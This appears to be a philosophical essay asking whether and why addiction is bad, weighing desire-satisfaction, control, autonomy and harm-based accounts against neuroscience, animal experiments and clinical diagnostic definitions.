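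Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, answer that the people in those scans had used heroin for about ten years, were taking methadone and had taken their last dose only a day earlier. Tolerance and withdrawal often hide sensitization that soon after a dose. The scans are also insensitive. By one estimate, dopamine must rise fivefold to change the signal by 10%, and in another study morphine changed it by 8–9% in former opioid users who weren't dependent. Robinson and Berridge admit that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory. They rely partly on studies in which pictures and other reminders of opioids activated the brain's reward regions and made users crave the drug.

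If the heroin scans show that people can feel euphoric without a rise in dopamine, they support the theory's claim that dopamine isn't what makes people feel good. But they also cast doubt on its claim that dopamine explains why people want more.

*Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it explains why motivation grows but not why nothing holds it back. The hypothesis is that frustration normally acts as a brake on how hard people pursue something, and that this brake fails in some drug users. Matan Cohen and Shir Atzil reject the simple view that dopamine is for wanting and the brain's opioids are for liking (AlphaGalileo, *Brain’s Reward System May Be About Energy, Not Pleasure, Study Finds*). They note that both are also active during stress, pain and immune responses, and suggest that both help regulate the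 body's energy.

This would change our view of what the chemicals do, but it wouldn't make the cocaine users enjoy the low dose or the patients with Parkinson's disease like their medicine more. Whether satisfying a craving does a person good depends much more on whether people can want something without liking it than on which chemicals are responsible.

### Is "wanting" a genuine attraction?

Heathwood suggested in 2014 that Berridge's "wanting" is merely behavioral desire, and that his own theory should count only the desires involved in liking. This isn't quite right, because "wanting" makes a thing gripping and urgent, whereas the man who turns on radios does it without excitement. Heathwood himself treats the quitting smoker's cravings as genuine attractions.

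In a note to his 2019 paper, Heathwood says that a genuine attraction to something is the state that makes a person take pleasure in it when he believes he has it. By this test, a craving for a drug that no longer gives the person pleasure isn't a genuine attraction, however urgent it feels, so satisfying the craving does him no good in itself.

Satisfying the craving may still spare him discomfort. A man who resists such a craving all evening feels restless and miserable, and he dislikes feeling that way. This dislike is as genuine as any attraction, so the theory can imply that the evening was bad for him without implying that the drug would be good for him.

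The distinction also suggests a flaw in Heathwood's argument that Parfit's case is impossible. He assumed that if you want something while it is happening, you enjoy it. That is plausible for genuine attraction but not for "wanting", because Parfit's addict might "want" the injection throughout and feel nothing.

### Choosing which cravings to have

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, holds that wanting normally works by changing how rewarding a thing is. Food tastes better to a hungry person, and she enjoys it less as she fills up. On this view, the exceptions often involve artificial interference with the dopamine system, as in addiction to amphetamine or cocaine. Wanting and liking usually go together in appetites for food, water and company, and they seem to have done so for the blogger who took up coffee to gain a new craving.

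For someone looking for a new craving, stimulant drugs are a poor choice, and so are dopamine medicines they don't need. Drugs aren't the only poor choices, though. Some gamblers and binge eaters show the same strong brain responses to cues as drug users do, and Robinson and Berridge now think that sensitization can develop in some people without drugs. Uncertain rewards may encourage it. Rats are more attracted to a signal that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food. So a craving for a food that is easy to get would be a better choice than a craving for gambling, where the rewards are uncertain.

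Choosing something enjoyable isn't enough. The drinkers who liked alcohol most at the start were among those most likely to develop a disorder, and they went on liking it. It matters whether wanting will outgrow enjoyment, which a person can't easily know in advance. Susceptibility to sensitization depends on genes, sex, hormones and past stress, among other things. Robinson and Berridge say that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, while under 4% of those who take prescribed opioids for pain develop a problem. Animal studies suggest that the pattern of use matters too, since rats that take cocaine in binges with breaks between them show the strongest sensitization.

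A bad choice can also be hard to reverse. Someone who sensitized himself to cocaine might still "want" it years after quitting and long after deciding that it wasn't worth having.

### Plato's leaking jars

This argument goes back at least to Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles says that to live well a man should "allow his desires to wax to the uttermost" and satisfy them all. Socrates answers with a story about two men who each own many jars. The first man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them with wine, honey and milk, which are hard to get, he stops worrying about them. The second man's jars leak, so he has to keep filling them day and night or suffer terrible pain. Socrates asks which man is happier.

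Callicles chooses the life of the man with leaky jars. He says the man with full jars no longer has any pleasure and lives like a stone, and that a pleasant life needs as much as possible to keep flowing in. Socrates points out that a great deal must then flow out as well, and asks whether a man who itches and can scratch himself all his life is living happily.

Parfit's addict has a desire that returns every morning. He will be in great pain if he doesn't satisfy it within the hour, but he always can. Socrates' story is less persuasive about him, and about coffee, since the man with the leaking jars has a hard life partly because wine and honey are scarce. The itch is a better example. Scratching feels good, but mostly because of the itch, and it would be strange to want an itch even if you could always scratch it.

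Socrates also argues from thirst. Thirst is painful, and drinking is pleasant only while the thirst lasts, so the pain and the pleasure stop together. He thinks nobody stops being well off and badly off at the same moment, so he concludes that pleasure and pain can't be the same as good and bad. This doesn't follow, because a person could be well off in one respect and badly off in another, and both could end at once. But his observation about thirst is a good one, since someone who enjoys satisfying a craving is usually still at least a little uncomfortable while doing so.

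### Is the unsatisfied craving the harm?

The simple desire theory already implies that a frustrated desire is bad in itself. Most cravings begin before the person can satisfy them, so most include some of this badness, even in a person who always gets what he craves in the end. This account comes closer than the disavowal view to identifying something bad in craving itself. It applies to the willing addict and the contented coffee drinker as well as to the smoker who wants to quit.

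Not every craving causes discomfort. In Parfit's case the desire causes none for the first hour, and the addict can satisfy it as soon as he wakes. Where a craving is uncomfortable, the discomfort may be slight, like a coffee drinker's longing before her first cup.

Some philosophers go further and say that frustrated desires are bad but satisfied ones add nothing good. Christoph Fehige defends a view of this kind, called antifrustrationism. If it is right, giving someone a new desire and then satisfying it makes him neither better nor worse off, so Parfit's drug doesn't benefit you. The coffee drinker gains nothing from having a craving and satisfying it, and she is worse off on mornings when she runs out of coffee. It would be sensible to have as few cravings as possible, which is roughly what Socrates' first man has done.

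This view implies that a wonderful day on which one small wish went unsatisfied would be worse than a day spent in dreamless sleep. Callicles' complaint about the stone seems fair here. One way to avoid this result is to say that pleasure is good whether or not it satisfies a desire the person already had. Plato noticed in the *Republic* that some pleasures, such as those of smell, come to people who weren't longing for anything.

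If pleasure is good in this way, a craving can be worth having when it makes something more enjoyable, as hunger often does with food and as the blogger found with coffee. A smoker's craving for the first cigarette of the day may not meet this condition, since much of the pleasure may be relief after a night without one.

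## The view that addiction is bad because it impairs control or causes harm

According to the control view, addiction is bad because the addict has lost some of his power to govern what he does. A smoker may enjoy every cigarette he craves and still be badly off if he would go on smoking after he had a good reason to stop. The view applies to both willing and unwilling addicts, since it doesn't matter whether they mind the craving.

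In February 2022, nearly a hundred people in Buenos Aires took cocaine that contained traces of carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid. Twenty-four died, and about seventy went to hospital in critical condition. Three of the survivors were back in hospital the day after their discharge because they had used the rest of the same cocaine. Burdman assumes in *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction* that these three were addicted, though nobody has published details about them. Presumably they knew what the drug could do and did not want to die.

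Cases like this are the best argument for the control view. Most people who enjoy a drug could give it up if the supply turned dangerous or a doctor found something wrong with their heart. That ability protects them even while they have no wish to stop. The willing addict lacks it, and so resembles the man in John Locke's example who wakes in a locked room, likes the company and gladly stays, without knowing that he couldn't leave.

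### Irresistible, or only hard to resist

Henden, Melberg and Røgeberg (2013), in *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?*, define an irresistible desire as one that a person is unable, at the time, to keep from acting on. Some philosophers think such a desire moves an addict the way a thug moves someone he throws out of a room. But compulsive behavior, unlike being thrown out of a room, usually involves purpose and care. Others compare the desire to a robber's threat, which the victim could refuse but cannot reasonably be expected to. Henden and colleagues doubt this too. Most people would excuse you for handing your money to a robber even if it left your child short of food for two weeks, but they would be less ready to excuse a compulsive shopper whose spending had the same result. This contrast is weaker for opioid withdrawal, which can bring fever, cramps and sleepless nights for up to a week.

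Clinicians use "compulsive" more loosely. They apply it when particular situations trigger a behavior, the person feels driven to it, often in spite of himself, and it becomes harder to resist the longer he tries. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder fit this description, yet many of them improve by practicing resistance. A woman who fears contamination from dogs may pat a dog and wait a little longer before washing at each session. She couldn't do this if she had lost all power to resist. Henden and colleagues think addiction is compulsive in this sense. Addicts can still choose something other than the drug, but doing so takes them far more effort than it takes other people.

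Pickard uses a thought experiment to challenge the idea that cravings are irresistible. A man with a serious drinking problem strongly craves his first vodka of the day. As he is about to drink it, a bartender he trusts tells him that the glass contains poison and no vodka. He won't drink it, however much he still wants vodka. Now suppose the glass contains nine parts vodka to one part poison, enough to make him sick but not to kill him. Some people would drink that, but if the share of poison were high enough, nobody would. The mixture is the better test, because pure poison wouldn't satisfy the craving. If Pickard's predictions are right, a person's beliefs about the consequences can affect what he does even when his craving is at its strongest.

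The three patients in Buenos Aires did something close to drinking the mixture. They may not have believed that the cocaine would hurt them again. Police recorded someone asking for a share after hearing that two acquaintances had ended up in hospital, and insisting that "in my case, it's gonna be fine." Burdman thinks their desire is also unusual. He contrasts it with that of Emilio, an imagined man who loved hunting as a boy, came to think it wrong, and gradually lost the urge to hunt. Burdman, like Holton and Berridge, says addictive desires resist this kind of weakening, and he adds that they return very often.

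This explanation doesn't require any single craving to be overwhelming, which is an advantage because addicts rarely rate their cravings near the top of the scale. It also distinguishes the addict from a tennis player who has dreamed for years of winning a major tournament. The player's desire may be stronger than the addict's, but it doesn't stop her from responding to reasons against what she is doing.

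### What addicts do when they have a reason to stop

In early experiments, researchers gave rats in bare chambers unlimited access to cocaine. The rats pressed the lever for it and neglected food and water, and 90% of them died within three weeks. This looked like proof of irresistible desire, but the rats had nothing else to do. Pickard's recent book has a title that fits their situation, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*

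Serge Ahmed gave rats one lever that delivered a drug and another that delivered sweet water. About 90% chose the water, even when the drug dose was high, the water took more work to get, and the rats had a long history of escalating drug use and showed signs of withdrawal. Marco Venniro and his colleagues offered the company of another rat instead of sweet water, and almost 100% chose company. Rats turned to the drug when company came with a moderate or strong electric shock or after a long delay.

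Rats in Ahmed's experiment may also have preferred sweet water partly because it came sooner. The water arrives within seconds, while a drug infusion takes tens of seconds to reach its peak, and rats dislike waiting. When the experimenters delayed both rewards, choices shifted toward the drug.

The closest counterpart in people is contingency management, a treatment that rewards addicts for staying off a drug. In a trial that Stephen Higgins and his colleagues published in 1994, 40 people dependent on cocaine received counseling, and half could also earn vouchers for goods when their urine tests were clean. Those with vouchers stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row during the 24-week treatment, compared with 6.0 weeks for the others. They were also more likely to complete the treatment (75% versus 40%).

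It is puzzling that a voucher works when the prospect of losing a home or a marriage has not. Pickard suggests that large rewards, such as training and a job, may outweigh the drug, while small ones may work by making people stop and deliberate. That would mean addicts can control their drug use but often don't unless something prompts them. The trial also shows that this control is limited, since even the people with vouchers were continuously abstinent, on average, for less than half the treatment period.

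The neuroscientist Carl Hart offered crack users repeated choices between a dose of cocaine and five dollars. They usually took a large dose, but they often gave up a small one for the money. Hart reports that when he raised the offer to twenty dollars, every user of crack or methamphetamine took the cash. These users knew they could buy drugs after the study, so the experiment shows only that they could put off a dose, not that they could quit.

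Kelly (2021), in *Understanding Addiction*, adds that addicts sometimes stop for a while to lower their tolerance, so that the drug works better. Kelly admits it is hard to say whether this is self-control or just another effect of wanting the drug.

Most addicts eventually quit. In 2011, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a survey of more than 40,000 American adults to estimate the lifetime chance of remission, which they put at 84% for people dependent on nicotine, 91% for alcohol, 97% for cannabis and 99% for cocaine. Half of those dependent on cocaine had recovered within about 5 years, compared with about 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. Critics of the disease view point out that most addicts stop by their mid-thirties, often without help. These estimates may be too high, because a household survey misses people who have died from their addiction and many who are in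 prison or homeless.

The evidence refutes the claim that addicts can't help taking their drug, but it is compatible with impaired control, just as a person with a bad limp can still cross a room for twenty dollars. Kelly cites studies in which addicts have more trouble than other people holding back impulsive responses, and show impairments in parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in self-control.

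### Ten cravings a day

Even if addicts can resist each craving, they often give in eventually. Pickard prefers an explanation from Chandra Sripada, who defended Frankfurt's addicts against control theories of responsibility, to the idea that the craving builds up until the addict gives in. On Sripada's account, controlling oneself involves noticing the temptation, keeping one's attention on other things, and reasoning about what to do. People sometimes make mistakes in each of these, just as they do in arithmetic, so someone who has to exercise control very often will sooner or later slip.

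Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each craving is a separate test and that the person's chance of passing never changes. The chance of getting through 30 days without a slip is then:

| Chance of resisting each craving | Two cravings a day | Ten cravings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 74% |

Someone who resists 99 cravings out of 100 has excellent self-control by most standards, but with ten cravings a day he will almost certainly give in within a month. Real cravings aren't independent, since a bad day can bring several lapses. Still, the table shows that a person can lapse regularly even if no craving is irresistible.

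This is a problem for the control view. The man with ten cravings a day may control himself as well as anyone else but have to do it more often, so it is not obvious that anything has damaged his control. One could reply that he still can't carry out his plans, and that this is what matters. But how bad that is depends on the consequences of a slip. He has little to regret if he gives in to chocolate once a month, but if he gives in to heroin after a month without it, he may die because his tolerance has fallen.

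### Judgment, plans and emotion

Some philosophers describe the impairment as a loss of autonomy. In *Addiction and autonomy*, Edmund Henden treats autonomy as a set of abilities to understand what one is doing, reflect on whether to do it, and carry out the decision. According to many theories, addiction mainly impairs the ability to carry out decisions. On one kind of theory, which Henden traces to Frankfurt, the addict truly wants to abstain even as he takes the drug. On another, his judgment changes when the drug is near, and he makes a choice that conflicts with what he wants in the longer term.

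The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained such changes by the way people discount the future. In his theory a reward worth A that is D hours away has a present value of

A / (1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 0.1, that a woman's whisky at 8 p.m. is worth 10 to her, and that a clear head at 8 the next morning is worth 20. She values them as follows:

| When she compares them | Whisky tonight | A clear head tomorrow |
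|---|---|---|
| At 8 a.m. today | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| At 8 p.m. today | 10 | 9.1 |

A drinker may prefer in the morning to stay sober but prefer by evening to drink. If she discounted the future by a fixed percentage each hour, her preference would never reverse, because the values of drinking and staying sober would rise in the same proportion as time passed. Neil Levy uses Ainslie's theory of these reversals to argue that addicts have impaired autonomy even though they take drugs because they want to. On his account, their judgments shift so often that they can't extend their will over time and live by their settled preferences.

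Matthews and Kennett, whose interviews with addicts provided evidence against the liberal account, put more weight on discouragement. After years of failure, some addicts still believe in the same sort of good life as everyone else but no longer think they can have it. Owen Flanagan adds shame, which he treats in *The shame of addiction* (2013) as part of addiction itself. On his account, addicts are ashamed both of failing to control themselves and of falling short of standards they accept.

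All of these theories are a better fit for an addict who wants to stop than for one who doesn't. Henden thinks many addicts don't want to stop, and cites a US government estimate from 2006. Of 21.1 million people whom officials classed as needing treatment for substance use but not getting it, only 4.5% thought they needed it. This is weak evidence that the rest were willing addicts, because some may have hoped to quit on their own and others may have had fairly mild problems.

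Henden himself proposes that disturbed emotion impairs autonomy earlier, when people form their preferences. Suppose a boy who can't calm himself when frightened discovers at fourteen that alcohol calms him. He never learns another way. By thirty he arranges his friendships and work around drinking, and he would sincerely say that drinking matters to him more than almost anything. He acts on his values and has no wish to stop. On Henden's view, he still isn't fully autonomous, because his trouble with emotion has shaped his idea of a good life.

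The proposal explains how a willing addict could have impaired autonomy, though Henden limits it to severe addictions and doesn't claim it covers all of them. But distress shapes many people's values. A woman who becomes devout after her child dies may also have found the one thing that consoles her, and we wouldn't normally say her faith isn't autonomous. Perhaps the difference is that the drinker can no longer consider other ways of living, but the devout woman may be just as unwilling to consider them. If we judge the two differently because faith helps her and drink harms him, we are no longer judging how they formed their values.

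### Kelly's disposition

Kelly's account is meant to cover both willing and unwilling addicts. In *Towards a Dispositionalist (and Unifying) Account of Addiction*, Kelly defines addiction as a systematic disposition to fail to control one's desires to engage in certain types of behavior. A disposition is a property that explains what a thing would do in certain circumstances. A vase that is always kept in bubble wrap is still fragile, because it would probably break if struck.

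"Systematic" rules out failures that happen only in unusual circumstances. A bowling ball would break if dropped from a skyscraper, but it isn't fragile, because that seldom happens to bowling balls. So Kelly asks how often a person would fail to control his desire across the choices that people like him could be expected to face, including whether to have a drink and whether to join a support group. Suppose Al would fail to control his desire for alcohol 85% of the time in 85% of these situations. Even if he never failed in the others, he would fail about 72% of the time overall. Kelly counts Al as an alcoholic even if he is happy to drink and has never tried to stop.

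The definition helps make sense of the American soldiers who took heroin in Vietnam. Lee Robins followed them after the war and found that only about 5% of those who had been addicted there were addicted again within ten months of coming home. Kelly suspects that many were never addicts, because losing control on a battlefield no more shows that someone's self-control is impaired than breaking when dropped from a skyscraper shows that a bowling ball is fragile. That seems too quick, since some of them may have been addicted in Vietnam and recovered when their surroundings changed, just as a person's health can improve after a move.

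Kelly concludes that harmless addictions are possible and gives the example of Ron, who has strong desires to drink and is systematically unable to control them when he tries. Ron has no friends or family for his drinking to hurt. He is rich and doesn't need to work, and a new treatment prevents withdrawal and every bad effect of alcohol on his health. Kelly thinks Ron is still an alcoholic, because he has the disposition but lacks some of its usual effects.

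If Ron is an addict, then addiction doesn't always cause harm of the usual kinds, but something about his condition may still be bad. A defender of the control view will say it is bad in itself that Ron tries to control his drinking and fails. One might also think that Ron's lack of friends is bad luck that makes the case look worse than it should. But even if he had friends who liked him drunk or sober, and stopped trying to drink less because he saw no point, he would still fail if he tried.

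Ron's lack of control seems like a broken smoke alarm in a house that never catches fire. The alarm is defective, but the people who live there are no worse off unless they worry about it. His lack of control does expose him to danger if the treatment stops working, and it is sensible to want to be rid of a danger. But anyone who thinks he is badly off even if the danger never comes must also claim that self-government is itself part of a good life. That claim is consistent with Ron's case, but it doesn't follow from Kelly's definition of addiction.

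### Holding one's breath

Breathing is a harder test for the control view. In the University at Buffalo discussion, Stephen Kershnar proposed that a desire compels a person if he lacks systematic control over acting on it, even when he judges that he ought not to. The desire for air seems to fit, and it is harder to resist than the desire for any drug. Nobody gives up breathing by an effort of will, whereas many thousands of people give up heroin, and hunger strikers have refused food until they died.

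Kelly replies that breathing comes from a bodily impulse, not a desire. That may exclude breathing from the definition of addiction, but the control view is also a claim about what is bad. If losing control of one's behavior is bad in itself, it should matter little which part of the nervous system causes the loss.

A defender could say that our control over breathing isn't *impaired*, because we all have equally little. But then the badness of addiction would depend on how much control other people have. If everyone were addicted to nicotine, no smoker would have less control than other people, but they would all still have trouble quitting when they needed to.

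A better reply is that we almost never have good reason to stop breathing. Being unable to stop is a misfortune only when we have such a reason, as when a man must cross a corridor full of poisonous smoke and breathes in halfway. Otherwise it does no harm and, as with the free diver, it may save lives.

This reply narrows the control view to the claim that an inability to stop is bad for a person when he has good reason to stop or is likely to have one. The smoker with damaged lungs has such a reason now, and most heroin users probably do too. The contented coffee drinker has none now, so her case depends on how likely she is to have one later. But these reasons come from what the habit does to the person's life, so the narrower control view depends on an account of harm.

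### Valuing the wrong thing

Summers offers one account of that reason, arguing that an addict misjudges the value of something and is wrong to act as she does. According to Summers, the mistake resists contrary evidence because the addict acts on impulse, without much thought, and reinforces the misvaluation each time. By contrast, a person who merely overrates a restaurant usually changes her mind after a few bad meals.

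The misvaluation account works well for the drinker who thinks an evening without alcohol is hardly worth having, but less well for Flanagan, who sincerely said he wanted not to use and kept using. If his judgment about the drug was right, it isn't clear what he misvalued. Summers says that the addict's behavior reveals a misvaluation, but this assumes that people value whatever they act to get. Gary Watson's example of the squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face suggests that they don't always.

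The philosopher George Graham replied to Summers in *Words, Worlds, and Addictions* (2015). Graham starts from the Latin *addictio*, meaning surrender, and says that many good things deserve our surrender, such as love for one's family, a passion for philosophy or the beauty of nature. He says we have to be careful about what we surrender to and how we do it.

Graham's distinction between what we surrender to and how we surrender is useful, even though a word's origin doesn't settle its current meaning and he accepts that "addiction" is also a medical term. A father may love his children, who are worth his devotion, in a way that leaves them no room to grow up. A man may surrender to a worthless pastime, such as memorizing old railway timetables, in a relaxed way that leaves time for everything else. If surrender can go wrong in either respect and can also go right in both, then it isn't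 bad in itself. Graham's examples also raise a doubt about Summers's proposal as a definition, since "addicted" would then apply only to people who had surrendered to the wrong thing or in the wrong way.

### Harm in the clinical definitions

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals calls its drug use diagnosis "addiction." The American DSM-5 defines "substance use disorder" as a problematic pattern of use leading to "clinically significant impairment or distress." The patient must also show at least two of eleven signs within a year, such as craving, tolerance, failed attempts to cut down, and neglect of work or family. Six or more signs make the disorder severe. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 uses the term "dependence," whose characteristic feature is a "strong internal drive" to use the substance, and treats harmful use as a separate diagnosis.

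| Diagnosis | What it requires | Does it require harm or distress? |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 substance use disorder | Two or more of eleven signs, with significant impairment or distress | Yes |
| ICD-11 dependence | Two or more of: impaired control; use taking priority over other things despite harm; bodily adaptation, such as tolerance or withdrawal | No, since impaired control and bodily adaptation are enough |
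| ICD-11 harmful pattern of use | Damage to the user's health, or behavior that harms someone else's health | Yes |
| ICD-11 gambling disorder | Impaired control, growing priority and continuing despite bad consequences, with significant distress or impairment | Yes |

Ron's diagnosis seems to depend on the manual. If he has built up a tolerance to alcohol, he meets two of the ICD-11's conditions for dependence, but if he isn't distressed, he doesn't have an alcohol use disorder under the DSM-5.

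Because the DSM-5 mentions distress, something like disavowal can also count toward a diagnosis. Suppose the unhappy smoker's harmless cigarettes upset him. He craves them and has tried and failed to cut down, so he has two of the signs, and his distress may be enough for a diagnosis. A man who smoked as much and had the same craving but was happy with it might not qualify. This makes sense for a manual meant to identify people who may need help, but it isn't evidence that the unhappy man's craving is worse in itself.

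### Wakefield on addiction and disorder

Jerome Wakefield, who studies the concept of mental disorder, separates the ideas that the DSM-5 combines. On his "harmful dysfunction" analysis, a person has a disorder only if something in him fails to do what it evolved to do and the failure harms him. A person whose toes never fully separated has a dysfunction, but he has no disorder if it doesn't harm him.

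Wakefield (2017) applies this to addiction in *Can the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis Explain Why Addiction is a Medical Disorder?*, a reply to the neuroscientist Marc Lewis. Lewis thinks addiction is not a brain disorder, because it comes from the brain's normal capacities for seeking pleasure and forming habits. Wakefield answers that drugs sensitize the brain to things it did not evolve to become sensitized to. He also distinguishes addiction from addictive disorder. According to Kelly, Wakefield thinks addiction is fundamentally about control over one's desires, and an addictive disorder is an addiction that does harm. If so, Ron has an addiction but no addictive disorder.

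This distinction is helpful because it lets people agree that Ron is an addict without agreeing that he is ill. It also correctly separates addiction from the harm it may or may not cause. The dysfunction alone doesn't make Ron's addiction bad, because what we evolved to do often differs from what is good for us. Contraception prevents the reproductive system from doing what it evolved to do, and many people are better off for using it.

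### Does a definition that includes harm answer the question?

If harm is part of the definition of addiction, Ron doesn't count as an addict, but we still don't know what, if anything, is wrong with his craving and his lack of control. Similarly, if a weed is any plant that grows where nobody wants it, then it is true that nobody wants weeds, but that doesn't tell us what is wrong with dandelions.

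Definitions of addiction that include severe costs aren't arbitrary. Pickard includes them because she wants to explain what she calls the puzzle of addiction, which is why people keep using drugs when the costs seem so much greater than the benefits. If nobody suffered from using drugs, there would be no puzzle. Her explanations include self-hatred, denial, identifying as an addict, having few other sources of relief, and giving too much weight to the near future.

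Kelly objects that these explanations mostly explain the puzzle away, because they imply that addicts don't see the harm or don't think it outweighs the benefit. Some addicts see clearly that the drug is ruining them and keep taking it. Kelly also thinks that denial and short-sightedness are ways of losing control. The first objection seems right about people like Flanagan. The second point stretches the meaning of "control" a good deal, since people who aren't addicted are often in denial about their health or their marriages.

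Harm and loss of control do more damage together than either does alone. A man who can stop when he wants to will probably give up a habit once it harms him too much. Ron can't stop, but his habit does him very little harm. When a habit is both harmful and hard to stop, the harm keeps accumulating after the person has noticed it and wants it to end. This explains why real addictions can be so much worse than ordinary mistakes, without implying that craving is bad in itself.

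It also means that nobody can tell from a craving alone how bad it is. Suppose the coffee drinker's doctor tells her that caffeine has become dangerous for her heart. She may have headaches for a week, miss her coffee for a month, and then get used to mornings without it. Or she may keep drinking four cups a day, hide them from her husband, and end up in hospital. Her craving before the doctor spoke might have felt the same in either case.
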